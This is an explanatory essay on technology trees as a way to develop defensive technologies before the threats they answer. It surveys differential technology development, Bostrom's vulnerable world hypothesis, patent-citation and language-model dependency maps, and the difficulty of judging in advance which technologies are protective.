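# Technology trees as a tool for developing safety and security technologies first

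## What is a technology tree, and why does the order of inventions matter for safety?

A technology tree is a map of capabilities in which arrows run from each prerequisite to what it makes possible. The name comes from strategy games, where players start with a few research options and unlock others as they finish each one. Francis Tresham's board game *Civilization* (1980) usually gets the credit for the first technology tree, and Sid Meier's 1991 computer game of the same name made the idea famous. Some researchers now propose mapping real technologies this way, including ones nobody has built yet, and publishing the maps so that developers and funders build defences before the corresponding dangers arise. A few groups, including the Foresight Institute in the United States, have begun to draw these maps.

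In a game, the designer decides which technologies depend on which, so the tree is correct by definition. Anyone who maps real technology has to discover the dependencies.

### Nodes, arrows and what they leave open

Each capability on the map is a node, and its prerequisites are the capabilities that must exist first. In the chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg notes that a telescope requires clear glass and a telegraph requires electricity. A computer requires switching components, which can be relays, vacuum tubes or transistors. The map therefore needs two kinds of arrow, because some nodes need all of several prerequisites and others need any one of them. People can sometimes identify a prerequisite very early. In 1714, Emanuel Swedenborg observed that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight.

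The word "tree" is slightly inaccurate, because a technology often has several prerequisites, while each twig on a tree grows from only one branch. Mathematicians call the structure a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points joined by one-way arrows, with no route that leads from a point back to itself. Loops are impossible because a prerequisite has to come first. If A had to exist before B, and B before A, neither would ever exist. Using computers to design better computers can look like a loop, but it isn't one when each generation of computers has its own point on the graph.

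A graph like this fixes only part of the order of events. For example, suppose it has five nodes: capabilities A, B and C, a threat that needs A and B, and a defence that needs A and C. The arrows allow sixteen different orders of arrival, and the defence comes before the threat in eight of them. Adding an arrow from the threat to the defence, as with a vaccine that nobody can develop without a sample of the new pathogen, rules out those eight orders. People can then only shorten the gap between the threat and the defence. So the first thing to check about a danger and its remedy is whether a path of arrows leads from the danger to the remedy, because that would force the danger to come first.

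A technology tree shows which inventions must come before others, but not how soon an invention will follow once its prerequisites exist. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and Sandberg notes that workshops of the time could probably have made the parts precisely enough, but engineers didn't finish building most of it until 1991. Timing also depends on money and interest, which the tree doesn't show.

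A roadmap, unlike a technology tree, sets target dates for needed technologies, and the organisations that will build them have usually agreed on it. *The Habitable Worlds Observatory Technology Development Plan* (2026), written for a proposed space telescope, is a similar current document. It grades each technology by importance: the mission cannot go ahead without a "threshold" technology, a "baseline" one generally has an older fallback, and an "enhancing" one would improve the science or make the work easier. It also grades each by urgency, so that complex or slow work starts early enough for a review of the mission concept. These grades assume the goal of building the telescope, whereas a technology tree needs no such goal or dates and can include technologies that nobody should build.

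A technology tree also differs from a chart of related fields. *Cosmos 1.0* (2025) maps a large body of emerging technologies and groups them by how close they are to one another, which helps an analyst find a new field or see its neighbours. But two technologies can be close without either depending on the other, and only dependence matters for the order of development.

### Building the defence first

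The argument for changing the order of inventions began with doubts about bans. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) judged that preventing a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible, because there are too many independent powers, there is too little surveillance, and some technologies need no rare material or large factory that an inspector could watch. A poorly enforced ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could destroy humanity if the banned technology is a destructive machine that copies itself in the natural environment.

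Bostrom argued that people can influence how fast technologies develop and potentially the order in which they arrive. He called for differential technological development, a policy of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Work that helps attack and defence equally counts as neutral, unless it is done by a country one trusts.

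By the same reasoning, it can be safer to develop a dangerous technology sooner. Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could shorten the period between the first dangerous nanomachines and adequate defences, whereas nanotechnology would do little about the risks of superintelligence. His recommendation depends heavily on this judgement about which technology protects against the other. About two decades later, Sandberg described the argument as still widely debated among people who work on AI safety.

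Sandbrink, Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Sandberg (2022) recast the idea for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development*. Their model is climate policy, where advancing low-emission technology reduces the harm from an older technology that nobody has managed to abolish. They offered the approach as one way to generate options, which then need wider scrutiny. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* by Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), gave the approach a new name but kept much the same content, which is to use the interactions between technologies to reduce specific risks across a whole portfolio. The approach is practical only if people can anticipate or identify what a technology will do and can shift its timing relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are "sometimes viable".

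In a summary of the preprint that Sandbrink and colleagues posted online, they sort risk-reducing technologies into three types, and Sandberg supplies examples.

- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States began to fit to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, reduce the chance of misuse. Sandberg adds that the military resented them, that their introduction lagged for years, and that somebody may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.
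- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave the risky technology as it was. A vaccine against a whole class of pathogens protects people whatever a laboratory does with one member of the class. (Sandberg's own first example is the seat belt, which a stricter reader might file under safety, and disputes over what counts as defensive go well beyond seat belts.)
- Substitute technologies give similar benefits with less risk, as the replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals did.

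### If everything gets built anyway

One objection to caring about the order of inventions is that every technology will arrive eventually. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) calls this premise the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The reasoning is that if funders neglect one route, another will open, or better instruments and understanding will make the neglected route easy enough to complete with very little effort.

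The conjecture could be false. Some possible capability might stay out of reach however long people worked on it, or people might never develop one that they could have had. Sandberg points out that the conjecture must fail if read strictly, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be even fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. But Sandberg calls this objection uninteresting, since what matters is whether an advanced civilisation, or some small group within it, could have any significant capability it wanted. The history of bans gives some support to a weaker form of the conjecture. Sandberg surveys bans on technologies ranging from margarine in Canada to blinding laser weapons. None was completely effective, but bans worked best where the technology needed large, visible facilities, where few people wanted it, or where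 one authority could decide on the ban and enforce it.

Suppose the conjecture is entirely true. Then a threat arrives at some date *T* and a working defence, if one is possible, at some date *D*, but the conjecture does not limit the gap between them. The exposure window is the time from the threat's arrival to the defence's, so it lasts *D* − *T* years, or no time if the defence comes first. Imagine two worlds that will end up with the same technologies if they survive, one with a window of twenty years and the other with a window of five. If each year inside the window carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe (an invented figure), the first world's chance of getting through is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 per cent, and the second's is about 90 per cent.

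*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) also argues that protective technology should ideally come before the technology it protects against. If it can't, a shorter gap gives other countermeasures, or luck, a better chance of preventing disaster until protection arrives. Delaying a dangerous technology also makes its arrival safer if institutions are getting better at handling such technologies. But Bostrom notes that if adequate protection is much harder to build than the weapon, or if the weapon keeps its advantage even once both technologies are mature, changing the order gives society more time without removing the vulnerability.

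Delaying a threat has some value of its own. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a formal model in which technology is irreversible and people learn about its dangers both by developing it and by waiting. In the model, restraint now keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. The model covers the pace of a technology and does not include defences, but the same learning could happen in any extra years before a threat arrives.

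Early technologies also shape the world that later ones enter, a slower effect that prerequisite arrows don't capture. According to Sandberg, the first technology to arrive attracts investment, sets the standard, gathers users whom a rival then has to win over, and influences public attitudes and the law. A substitute that arrives ten years later must overcome all of this, even if it is better.

Sandberg gives two counterfactual histories. In the first, vaccines come before long-range sea voyages. Developing vaccines didn't require ships, and Chinese sources document inoculation against smallpox from 1549, with hints of the practice several centuries earlier. Sandberg says the reversed order would have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World. I think most historians would agree that this claim is too strong, since somebody would still have had to carry the vaccine across the Atlantic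 and give it to people whose land the colonizers had come to take.

 What the example does establish is that the order was open.

In the second history, space rocketry comes before radioactivity and nuclear weapons. Some people might have been living off the Earth by the time anyone could build a bomb, which would have made a nuclear war much less likely to kill everybody. Sandberg claims only "some possibility" of this. He is right to be cautious, because settlements need much more than rockets, and the same rockets can carry warheads.

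A funder can change the order of some inventions more easily than others. Sometimes several inventors reach the same thing at about the same time, because the preconditions are in place and many people want it, so a funder has little room to change anything. Other inventions are what Sandberg calls "sleeping beauties", which people know of for a long time before anyone makes the effort to develop them, as happened with semaphore systems for sending messages over long distances. Many technologies also develop slowly and independently of one another, so which of them arrives first is highly contingent. Sandberg's account gives a good reason to look for pairs of technologies whose order is open, but it doesn't estimate how common each case is, so the number of such pairs is unknown.

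### Looking into the urn

The proposal to map technologies came out of a dispute about the role of luck in invention. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. When Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough.

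The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, or more precisely, that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By that Bostrom means a world with limited preventive policing, limited global governance and a wide range of human motives, in which a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. If it is, general protection would require far stronger policing and global governance, and in one of the paper's scenarios everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones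 around their neck.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, objects that the urn makes invention look random and so favours remedies based on surveillance after the fact. He would rather look into the urn, find the black balls and leave them there. That requires a map of technological space, a real "tech tree", on which analysts would mark the risks of each branch. A car, for example, has tens of thousands of parts, and a breakdown looks hopeless to its owner, but a good mechanic manages with a compressed mental picture of which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. Ćirković argues that technology always allows such a picture because engineers develop it in discrete steps that they can usually justify from established or neighbouring technologies.

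The analogy with a mechanic is weaker than it looks, because mechanics have seen many broken cars, all of which somebody designed, while nobody has ever seen a finished technology tree. Ćirković answers the objection that the space is too complex to map by citing confident claims of impossibility that turned out to be wrong, such as Auguste Comte's claim that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars. But anyone could cite such examples in support of any project, including the ones that failed. Ćirković concedes that they don't show the problem to be solvable, but says that the burden of proof lies with the sceptic. A funder paying for the map might reasonably put that burden on the people proposing it.

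Bostrom's 2019 paper had already modified the urn in ways that bring it close to a technology tree. Differential development makes little sense if nobody can predict a ball's colour, so the paper adds textures that give a clue to it. The paper also adds strings, so that drawing one ball pulls out others linked to it, and makes the urn tubular, because some technologies must emerge before anyone can reach others.

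The two authors differ more over what to do with the knowledge. Ćirković wants to steer away from the black balls. If the completion conjecture holds, this only delays them, because somebody will eventually draw them. Combined with differential technology development, the map has a more modest use. It can help find defences that could be developed earlier and the prerequisites that are holding them up. Ćirković grants that even a map of safe destinations cannot guarantee that anyone will reach them.

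The claim to test has three parts: that people can map future technology accurately enough for the map to be useful, that the map shows which protective work should come first, and that publishing it changes what developers build and funders support. Any one of these could be false even if the others are true. An accurate map might leave it unclear which technologies protect people, and a map that made this clear might not reach anyone able to fund the work.

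## How are maps of technological dependencies made, and how accurate are they?

Mapmakers identify dependencies mainly from patent citations, experts who work backwards from a goal, and language models that process research papers. It is fairly easy to check a map's accuracy about the past by comparing its dependencies with how existing technologies came about. But people who want to build a defence early need a map that is accurate about technologies nobody has built yet, and accuracy about the past doesn't guarantee that.

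### Working backwards from a goal

Expert elicitation means putting structured questions to specialists and recording their judgements. To make a technology tree this way, a mapmaker starts with a capability that somebody wants or fears, such as a sensor that detects any dangerous pathogen in airport air, and asks specialists what would have to exist before anyone could build it. They might name a way to collect particles from a large volume of air, a very cheap way to read genetic material, and software that can flag harmful sequences that aren't in any database. The mapmaker then asks the same question about each of these, and follows each branch down until it reaches something that already exists. At every step, the mapmaker also has to ask whether the technology in question needs all of the items named or only one of them.

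Ćirković lists several techniques that a mapmaker could combine, including relevance trees, which repeatedly split a goal into its requirements, and Delphi surveys. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, so nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public. *RoadMapper* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that together write a roadmap for a research problem in much less time than experts need. None of these methods checks whether the dependencies on the map are correct, and experts who agree may only be agreeing on the route their field already expects to take.

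Experts have least to offer on distant nodes, since none of them has built anything similar. For these, some mapmakers use exploratory engineering, which looks for techniques that are, in a definition Ćirković quotes, "compatible with known physics, and could plausibly be reached" by future scientists. Its designs lead to an understanding of what some future manufacturing process could produce, according to LessWrong's entry *exploratory engineering*, whereas designs in ordinary engineering lead to a product.

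Rockets are the standard example. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) gives the version told by K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to promote the method. In the early twentieth century, nobody had the metalworking or the expertise to build a large aerospace vehicle. But engineers understood the physics of rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure reasonably well, so those who studied the matter were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit. A mapmaker of the time could have drawn orbital flight as a node, with large, light metal structures as a prerequisite, decades before anyone could make them.

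Drexler applied the same reasoning to factories that place atoms precisely. According to the Foresight Institute's *Part I*, his book *Nanosystems* (1992) argued from the laws of physics and extrapolations of known chemistry. Open Philanthropy lists capabilities he derived, including computers that perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt and production systems that double their capital stock in under 10⁴ seconds (just under three hours). The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias, accepted that physical law allows such factories but objected that the method "says little about how fast we will acquire these capacities". Hanson guessed that 27 years of work had covered 10 to 30 per cent of the distance, which left one to three centuries to go. That estimate is rough and assumes steady progress, but the objection holds, because exploratory engineering can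 show that a node belongs on the map without showing how many nodes lie between it and current technology.

A forecast can also correctly predict a technology but be wrong about what it depends on. In October 1945, the writer Arthur C. Clarke published an article in *Wireless World* on relaying radio signals through satellites that stay above the same part of the Earth. According to UN News (2008), the article established that the idea was feasible, and in 1964 Syncom 3 became the first geostationary satellite. But Clarke's satellites had people on board, according to NASA's history. CBS News explains that the transistor had not yet been invented, and Clarke expected that crews would have to replace used vacuum tubes. A technology tree based on the article would have had an arrow from crewed space stations to communications satellites. The first space station, Salyut 1, was launched in 1971,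 seven years after Syncom 3. A government that followed that arrow to get satellite communications would have spent money on life support that the satellites didn't need.

### Counting patent citations

Patents cite earlier patents, so patent offices hold a large record of which inventions build on which. In *Topology and Evolution of Technology Innovation Networks*, Valverde, Solé and colleagues analysed 2.8 million American patents joined by 18 million citations, treating each citation as pointing to something the new invention required. Their main finding was that a patent's chance of receiving a new citation rises in proportion to the number it already has, though old patents eventually attract fewer citations. They interpret this as useful inventions being used again and again. But the pattern could also arise if inventors and their lawyers simply cite the patents that everyone else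 cites, so a citation may not show that the new invention required the earlier one.

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, avoided the problem of single citations by adding them up. They took 9.83 million American patents, going back to 1836, and sorted them into about 650 technological domains using the patent office's classification codes. For every year from 1947 they calculated what share of each domain's citations went to each other domain. They then tested a simple idea, that a domain grows faster when the domains it draws on are growing fast. In their model, long-run growth settles at

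*gᵢ* = *aᵢ* + *β* Σⱼ *Wᵢⱼ* *gⱼ*

Here *gᵢ* is the growth rate of domain *i*, *aᵢ* is the part that comes from the domain's own research effort, *Wᵢⱼ* is the share of its citations that go to domain *j*, and *β* sets how strongly growth spreads along the citations. In one of their examples, research effort grows by 2 per cent a year in one domain and 5 per cent in another. If each domain draws only on itself, the two grow at those rates. If each gives half of its citations to the other, the slower one grows at 2.75 per cent and the faster one at 4.25. From the real data, they estimated *β* at 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 over ten, so the spillovers are large.

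To test their network model's predictions, Pichler and colleagues fitted it to data from 1947 to 2002 and then forecast the number of patents in each domain for every year from 2003 to 2017. They compared its errors with those of a standard statistical forecast that extrapolates each domain from its own history. The network model did better in every year, and its error was about 20 percentage points smaller on average (for example, 40 per cent instead of 60). The gain rose to 28 points when they gave the model the actual later growth of neighbouring domains, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Without that information, the network improved the forecast in 63 per cent of domains. The improvement was statistically significant in 41 per cent, and in 18 per cent the network made the forecast significantly worse.

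This is good evidence, which most maps lack, that the links between technologies help predict the future. But the model forecasts how active a field will be, and a funder who wants a defence to come first needs to know which inventions will arrive and in what order. The network also isn't a technology tree, since two domains can cite each other. Some of the dependencies are hard to take literally. In one version of the model, five domains gain more from extra research in some other domain than from extra research in their own. All five draw heavily on the class for medical diagnosis and surgery, even though one of them is multipurpose hand tools, and making a penknife doesn't depend on surgery.

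Pichler and colleagues also acknowledge that they kept the list of domains fixed and so ignored the emergence of breakthrough technologies. They took that list from the latest classification system, but a forecaster working in 2002 would have had only the categories that existed then.

### Language models that read the papers

*The Scientific Contribution Graph* (Jansen, May 2026) is the largest attempt to extract prerequisites directly from research. Its software works in four stages.

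1. It chooses papers. The starting point was a collection of about 120,000 papers on computational linguistics. The software then repeatedly adds the open-access papers that it most needs in order to trace the prerequisites found so far.
2. A language model reads the full text of each paper and lists its contributions, about nine on average, with a name and a description for each. A contribution can be an algorithm, a dataset, a theory, a tool or even a new way of posing a problem.
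3. For each contribution, the model lists the earlier work that it builds on, with a short explanation and a reference. There are about six such prerequisites per contribution.
4. The model matches each prerequisite to a particular contribution in the paper cited, and draws a link between the two. For example, one paper introduced "entailment trees", which set out the steps from a set of facts to a conclusion. It cites an earlier paper about drawing conclusions from several premises, and the model links the trees to the task which that paper defined.

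The result covers 655,000 papers, with 6 million contributions as nodes and 36 million prerequisite links. Processing costs about ten cents a paper.

Jansen checked the nodes by listing the contributions of 25 papers by hand. The software had found 91 per cent of them, along with many valid ones missing from the manual list. When an outside expert paid by Jansen repeated the exercise, the figure was 94 per cent. A similar check of the prerequisites for 25 contributions found that 10 of the 149 listed by the software were wrong and that it had missed nine others. Most of the errors were weak connections or reversed dependencies, and a reversed dependency is about the worst mistake a technology tree can contain. Jansen relied on two other language models to judge a random sample of 250 finished links. GPT-5.5 rejected 4 per cent of them and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 12 per cent.

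Those error rates are low for a single link, but errors accumulate along a path. If errors are independent, a chain of five links is entirely correct about 82 per cent of the time at the lower rate and 53 per cent at the higher one. A critical path on a real map could easily have more than five links. Jansen's graph labels each link as high or low confidence, and keeping only the high-confidence links lowers the error rate to between 1 and 8 per cent.

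In *Intern-Atlas*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a similar map in the same spring from 1.03 million papers on AI, with 9.4 million links. Their software sorts the links into seven types, such as "extends" and "background", and discards any link whose supporting quotation doesn't appear in the citing paper. They compared the map with family trees of methods taken from 30 survey articles. It contained 91 per cent of the methods, and they could recover about 90 per cent of the relations as paths through the map. The link types suit a history of ideas better than a technology tree, though. When the software traces a method's ancestry, it follows "replaces" links but leaves out "uses component" links. A builder must have a method's components first but can often do without whatever the method replaced.

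### What the arrows leave out

The manual checks measure whether a link matches what a paper's authors wrote about their own work, not whether they could have done that work without the earlier result. *Sci-Reasoning* (2026) makes this difference easier to see by labeling the role each predecessor played. Some supplied a method or a necessary resource, but others served only as a benchmark or as inspiration from another field. Inspiration can matter a great deal to the history of an idea without being a prerequisite.

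Finding out whether something was necessary requires knowing what else would have worked. Sometimes there is historical evidence because two teams reached the same capability in different ways, as with the relays and vacuum tubes of early computers. Jansen's graph can't show directly that either route will do. Each node belongs to one paper, so two papers that reach the same capability by different routes produce two nodes, and the graph doesn't mark them as alternatives. If nobody tried the other route, there is no paper or patent to find. Experts can still discuss an untried route if asked, although they may dismiss it for the same reasons that nobody tried it.

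A map drawn from the historical record will tend to show too few routes to a technology, which makes each prerequisite look more necessary than it is. A regulator may restrict a supposedly essential ingredient of a weapon and then find that people can build the weapon without it. A funder may give up on a defence because its one recorded route is blocked, even though others may exist.

Missing nodes are harder to deal with because nobody knows where they are. Patents and papers contain only what somebody has already done and chosen to publish. Jansen's public graph contains only open-access work, and Jansen notes that much of the literature in biology and materials science is behind paywalls. Exploratory engineering adds technologies that nobody has built, but only those that somebody has thought of. Clarke, for example, understood orbits very well but did not anticipate the transistor.

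### Testing maps against the future

Jansen also ran a test that comes closer to prediction, with 2,000 problems, each built around a contribution published between 2021 and 2025. A language model is given a description of that contribution and a list of 100 others, none more recent, and has to rank the true prerequisites first. The wrong answers are deliberately similar to the target contribution. To limit the role of memory, Jansen separately scored the problems from papers published after each model's training data ended.

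The score is mean average precision. Suppose that three of the 100 candidates are true prerequisites and a model ranks them second, fourth and seventh. Among the candidates up to each of those places, the share that are true prerequisites is 1/2, 2/4 and 3/7. These shares average 0.48, and the model's score is the mean of such averages over all the problems. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random ranking got 0.12. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 0.48 on the 205 problems from after its cutoff, so its rankings were typically about as good as the one in the example. It got 0.53 on older problems, but memory may explain some of the difference. GPT-4o-mini, released about two years earlier, got 0.14, and scores have risen so fast since then that 0.48 will probably soon look low.

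The task is easier than mapping future technologies because the list always includes the right answers and every target is something that somebody managed to build. The right answers come from the graph itself, so a candidate that would have worked by another route counts as wrong.

Scores fall sharply when there is no list to choose from. *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) gave AI systems the names of 25 research topics that had become prominent by 2024, and asked them to name the obscure early work behind each one using only evidence from before 2024. The best system scored 10.1 per cent on a measure that rewards right answers and penalises wrong guesses. The test is harsh, and it bears only indirectly on prerequisites, because *BackTrend* defines a precursor by its rising popularity and does not require that it caused anything. For example, it counts language models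 that look up documents before answering as a precursor to large language models, although a large language model can be built without them.

Such forecasts are hard to score. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that an older open model, Qwen2.5, beat GPT-4.1 at anticipating later papers, but Qwen2.5 also made broader forecasts, and the study could not determine how much of its lead came from that. A vague forecast is more likely to come true but less useful for deciding what to fund. Wrong predictions are also hard to identify because, as *Hakken* (2026) points out, a predicted discovery that hasn't appeared may just not have been made yet.

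A test on past data can overstate a map's accuracy if the map includes information from after the date of the prediction. Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, asked six language models which drug targets (the molecules in the body that drugs act on) would enter a first trial for a disease in the following year. On their own, the models did about as well as a simple count of each target's past trials in the same area of medicine. Five of the six clearly beat that baseline when given an up-to-date graph of biomedical knowledge, but the paths through the graph usually included the trial that the models were supposed to predict. Evidence from before the decision date added little, if anything. Tests of a technology tree on past developments therefore need to use the tree as it stood before those developments.

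Older forecasts by human experts at least avoid this problem. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, some of them from a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to rate how true each was. The average rating was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true. Forecasts about information technologies such as sensors averaged 0.87, and forecasts about physical ones such as weapons and vehicles averaged 0.65. Protective systems, the category nearest to defence, scored 0.67.

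That looks far better than the 14 per cent success rate that Fye and colleagues found in 2013 for forecasts eleven or more years ahead. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if it existed anywhere by 2020, even experimentally. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the forecast year, missing it by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that year. It seems much easier to foresee that a technology will exist than when. Kott and Perconti also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they didn't count technologies that arrived without anyone having forecast them, which they regard as an equally serious failure.

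None of these figures measures order, and forecasts can score well on dates while getting the order wrong. Suppose somebody forecasts a defence in 15 years and the threat it answers in 20, but the threat arrives in year 14 and the defence in year 19. Both forecasts succeeded by the rule of Fye and colleagues, yet the defence came five years after the threat. Forecasts can also get the order right when both dates are badly wrong, for example if a threat and its defence share a prerequisite that arrives ten years late.

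A direct test of accuracy would take an old map, list the pairs of technologies whose order it implied, and count how many pairs arrived in that order. The forecasts that Kott and Perconti collected could provide material for such a test. Many originally had a condition attached, such as "X by 2020, if research on Z goes well enough", which amounts to an arrow from Z to X on a map. Kott and Perconti removed these conditions so that every forecast would have the same simple form. The actual order would have to come from a careful history. *Order in Innovation* (2023) offers a prototype, which arranges the precursors of past breakthroughs in a directed acyclic graph because dates alone don't show which step was holding up the rest.

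### Is the space too complex to map?

Ćirković's main reply to this charge is that past claims of impossibility have proved wrong, which is a weak argument. But he also presents a stronger form of the sceptic's case. If nobody has predicted a technology so far, its links to existing knowledge are probably weak and indirect, so the nodes that matter most may be the hardest to find. The worst threats may also work through society, for instance through neurotechnology that distorts public debate, and such threats would be much harder to model than a bomb. He answers that a map can include probabilities, and that mathematical methods exist for combining uncertain and conflicting judgements. His example is a technique used in the aerospace industry, which scores technologies against several criteria and combines the scores into a ranking.

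The number of technologies is no longer a good reason to give up on mapping them. Jansen's graph has six million nodes, and the computing cost about $80,000. The graph also supports Ćirković's view that technology is mappable, since the software relies on authors' explanations of how each step builds on neighbouring work. But they wrote those explanations afterwards. A step that is easy to justify in hindsight may have been impossible to see beforehand, and the point about thin connections still stands. The aerospace technique doesn't help here, because it only ranks options already listed.

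A stronger argument for his case is that a map drawn for safety can be small. It has to cover only the technologies closely connected to one danger and the defences against it, perhaps a few dozen nodes, so specialists can debate each dependency. A missing node does harm only if it opens a quicker route to the danger or to the defence. To test whether people can find most of those routes in advance, researchers could draw and date such maps now, then ten years later score how well they predicted the order in which technologies arrived.

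## Can defensive technologies be identified in advance?

Even with a perfectly accurate map of dependencies, a funder deciding which technologies to speed up would have to judge which ones protect people and which endanger them. Well-informed people often make opposite judgements about the same technology. The answer is clear for some technologies long before anyone builds them, but for many others it depends on who will own them and what else will exist by then, so a fixed label of "defensive" can mislead.

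### The same technology with opposite labels

Michael Nielsen (2024), a researcher at the Astera Institute, writes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that when he discusses whether particular technologies are defensive, people often deny that there is any ambiguity, but for incompatible reasons. Some consider brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive because they might help people keep up with advanced AI. Others consider them obviously offensive because a company or government might use them to dominate individuals.

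Nuclear weapons raise the same difficulty. A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate, for example because they are on submarines at sea. These weapons are meant to deter other countries from using theirs, but they look offensive because they can devastate another country. Nielsen thinks the right label, offensive or defensive, may depend on the owner's institutions, its doctrine on the use of force, its relations with other countries, and how easily it could use the same weapons to strike first. Identical submarine fleets could therefore deserve different labels in different countries.

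Whether a technology counts as defensive can depend on the other side's weapons. Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme was supposed to shield the United States from long-range missiles, which sounds clearly defensive. But many analysts argued that it would upset the balance in which each superpower held back because the other could retaliate. With less to fear from retaliation, the United States would be more able to strike first, and the Soviet Union might do something rash in response.

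Some people see geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as a remedy for climate change. One method is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. Bostrom's 2019 paper warns against developing any form of geoengineering that would let random individuals drastically change the climate. Alan Robock, an expert on stratospheric particles, has pointed out that spraying them might disrupt the Indian monsoon, and with it the food supply of a large part of the world's population. Bostrom's worry is about who would be in control, so it wouldn't apply to a programme that only a large group of governments could run, while Robock's would apply whoever was in charge.

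Nielsen accepts that current technologies are often easier to judge, and gives aircraft safety engineering and flame-retardant building materials as clear examples of protective work. The flame retardants are a less clear example than they seem, because one of them, HBCD, was widely used in polystyrene insulation before it was found to accumulate in living things. Governments agreed in 2013 to phase it out.

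Labels also change over time. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence and surveillance among the technologies that could reduce a wide range of risks. Nielsen suspects that few people would now put superintelligence on that list, and he expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He wonders how much such opinions depend on which dangers people are discussing at the time. This matters more as funders begin to rely on these labels, because a wrong one could lead them to fund a technology that increases the risks they wanted to reduce.

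### Too early to know, too late to change

In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces scatter radar waves. As Sandberg tells it, Ufimtsev heard that this work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors saw no reason to block its publication. American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth aircraft. Sandberg asks how anyone else could hope to judge a technology in advance if Cold War military censors could not see the relevance of this one.

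The censors had a harder task than someone building a technology tree would, though, because they started from a piece of physics and had to imagine everything that somebody might do with it. Someone building a tree could start from an aircraft that radar can't detect and ask what it would need. They might well have listed a way to calculate how much radar a given shape reflects, but they would first have had to think of including the aircraft in the tree.

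Working backwards from a harmful technology also flags too many earlier ones, and the label "dangerous" is less informative the further a node is from any particular harm. *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use* notes that nuclear weapons required metallurgy, and that the scientists who studied metals probably had no idea where their research would lead. Even if they had known, labeling metallurgy dangerous would have been useless, because bridges and surgical instruments depend on it too.

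David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology cheaply early on, before they know what it will do, but by the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it and change is expensive. The dilemma is particularly awkward for makers of technology trees, who have to judge technologies before they exist.

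A technology adopted for safety can turn out to cause a different harm, as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did. From the 1930s they replaced poisonous or flammable refrigerants, so someone mapping technologies at the time would have labelled them a substitute technology. According to Brink News, the stability that made CFCs attractive also allowed enough of them to reach the stratosphere to damage the ozone layer.

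*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma, a tension between knowledge and control, is more severe for some issues than for others, and that societies have managed risks better where they understood how the harm comes about, even when the technology was new. The 2022 working paper by Sandbrink, Sandberg and others adds that changing the relative timing of technologies can still help late in the spread of a harmful one. For example, replacements for CFCs were worth developing long after CFCs had become common.

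### When foresight works

Sandberg's reply to the sceptics is that judgements about future technologies are often unreliable but not always. He thinks useful anticipation is generally easier under any of three conditions:

- The risk follows from a defining feature of the technology. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so people could foresee that nuclear weapons would be more destructive long before anyone built one.
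- The technology improves in small steps. The cost of reading DNA has fallen exponentially, and anyone who extends the trend can see that it will become almost impossible to keep one's genome private.
- The technology spreads slowly, unevenly or under control. Cars gave engineers time to observe accidents and develop safety features.

These conditions are less helpful for mapping future technologies than they first appear, because only the first applies to a distant node with no working precursor. Slow spread lets people observe a technology only once it exists, and a trend has to start from an earlier version of the technology.

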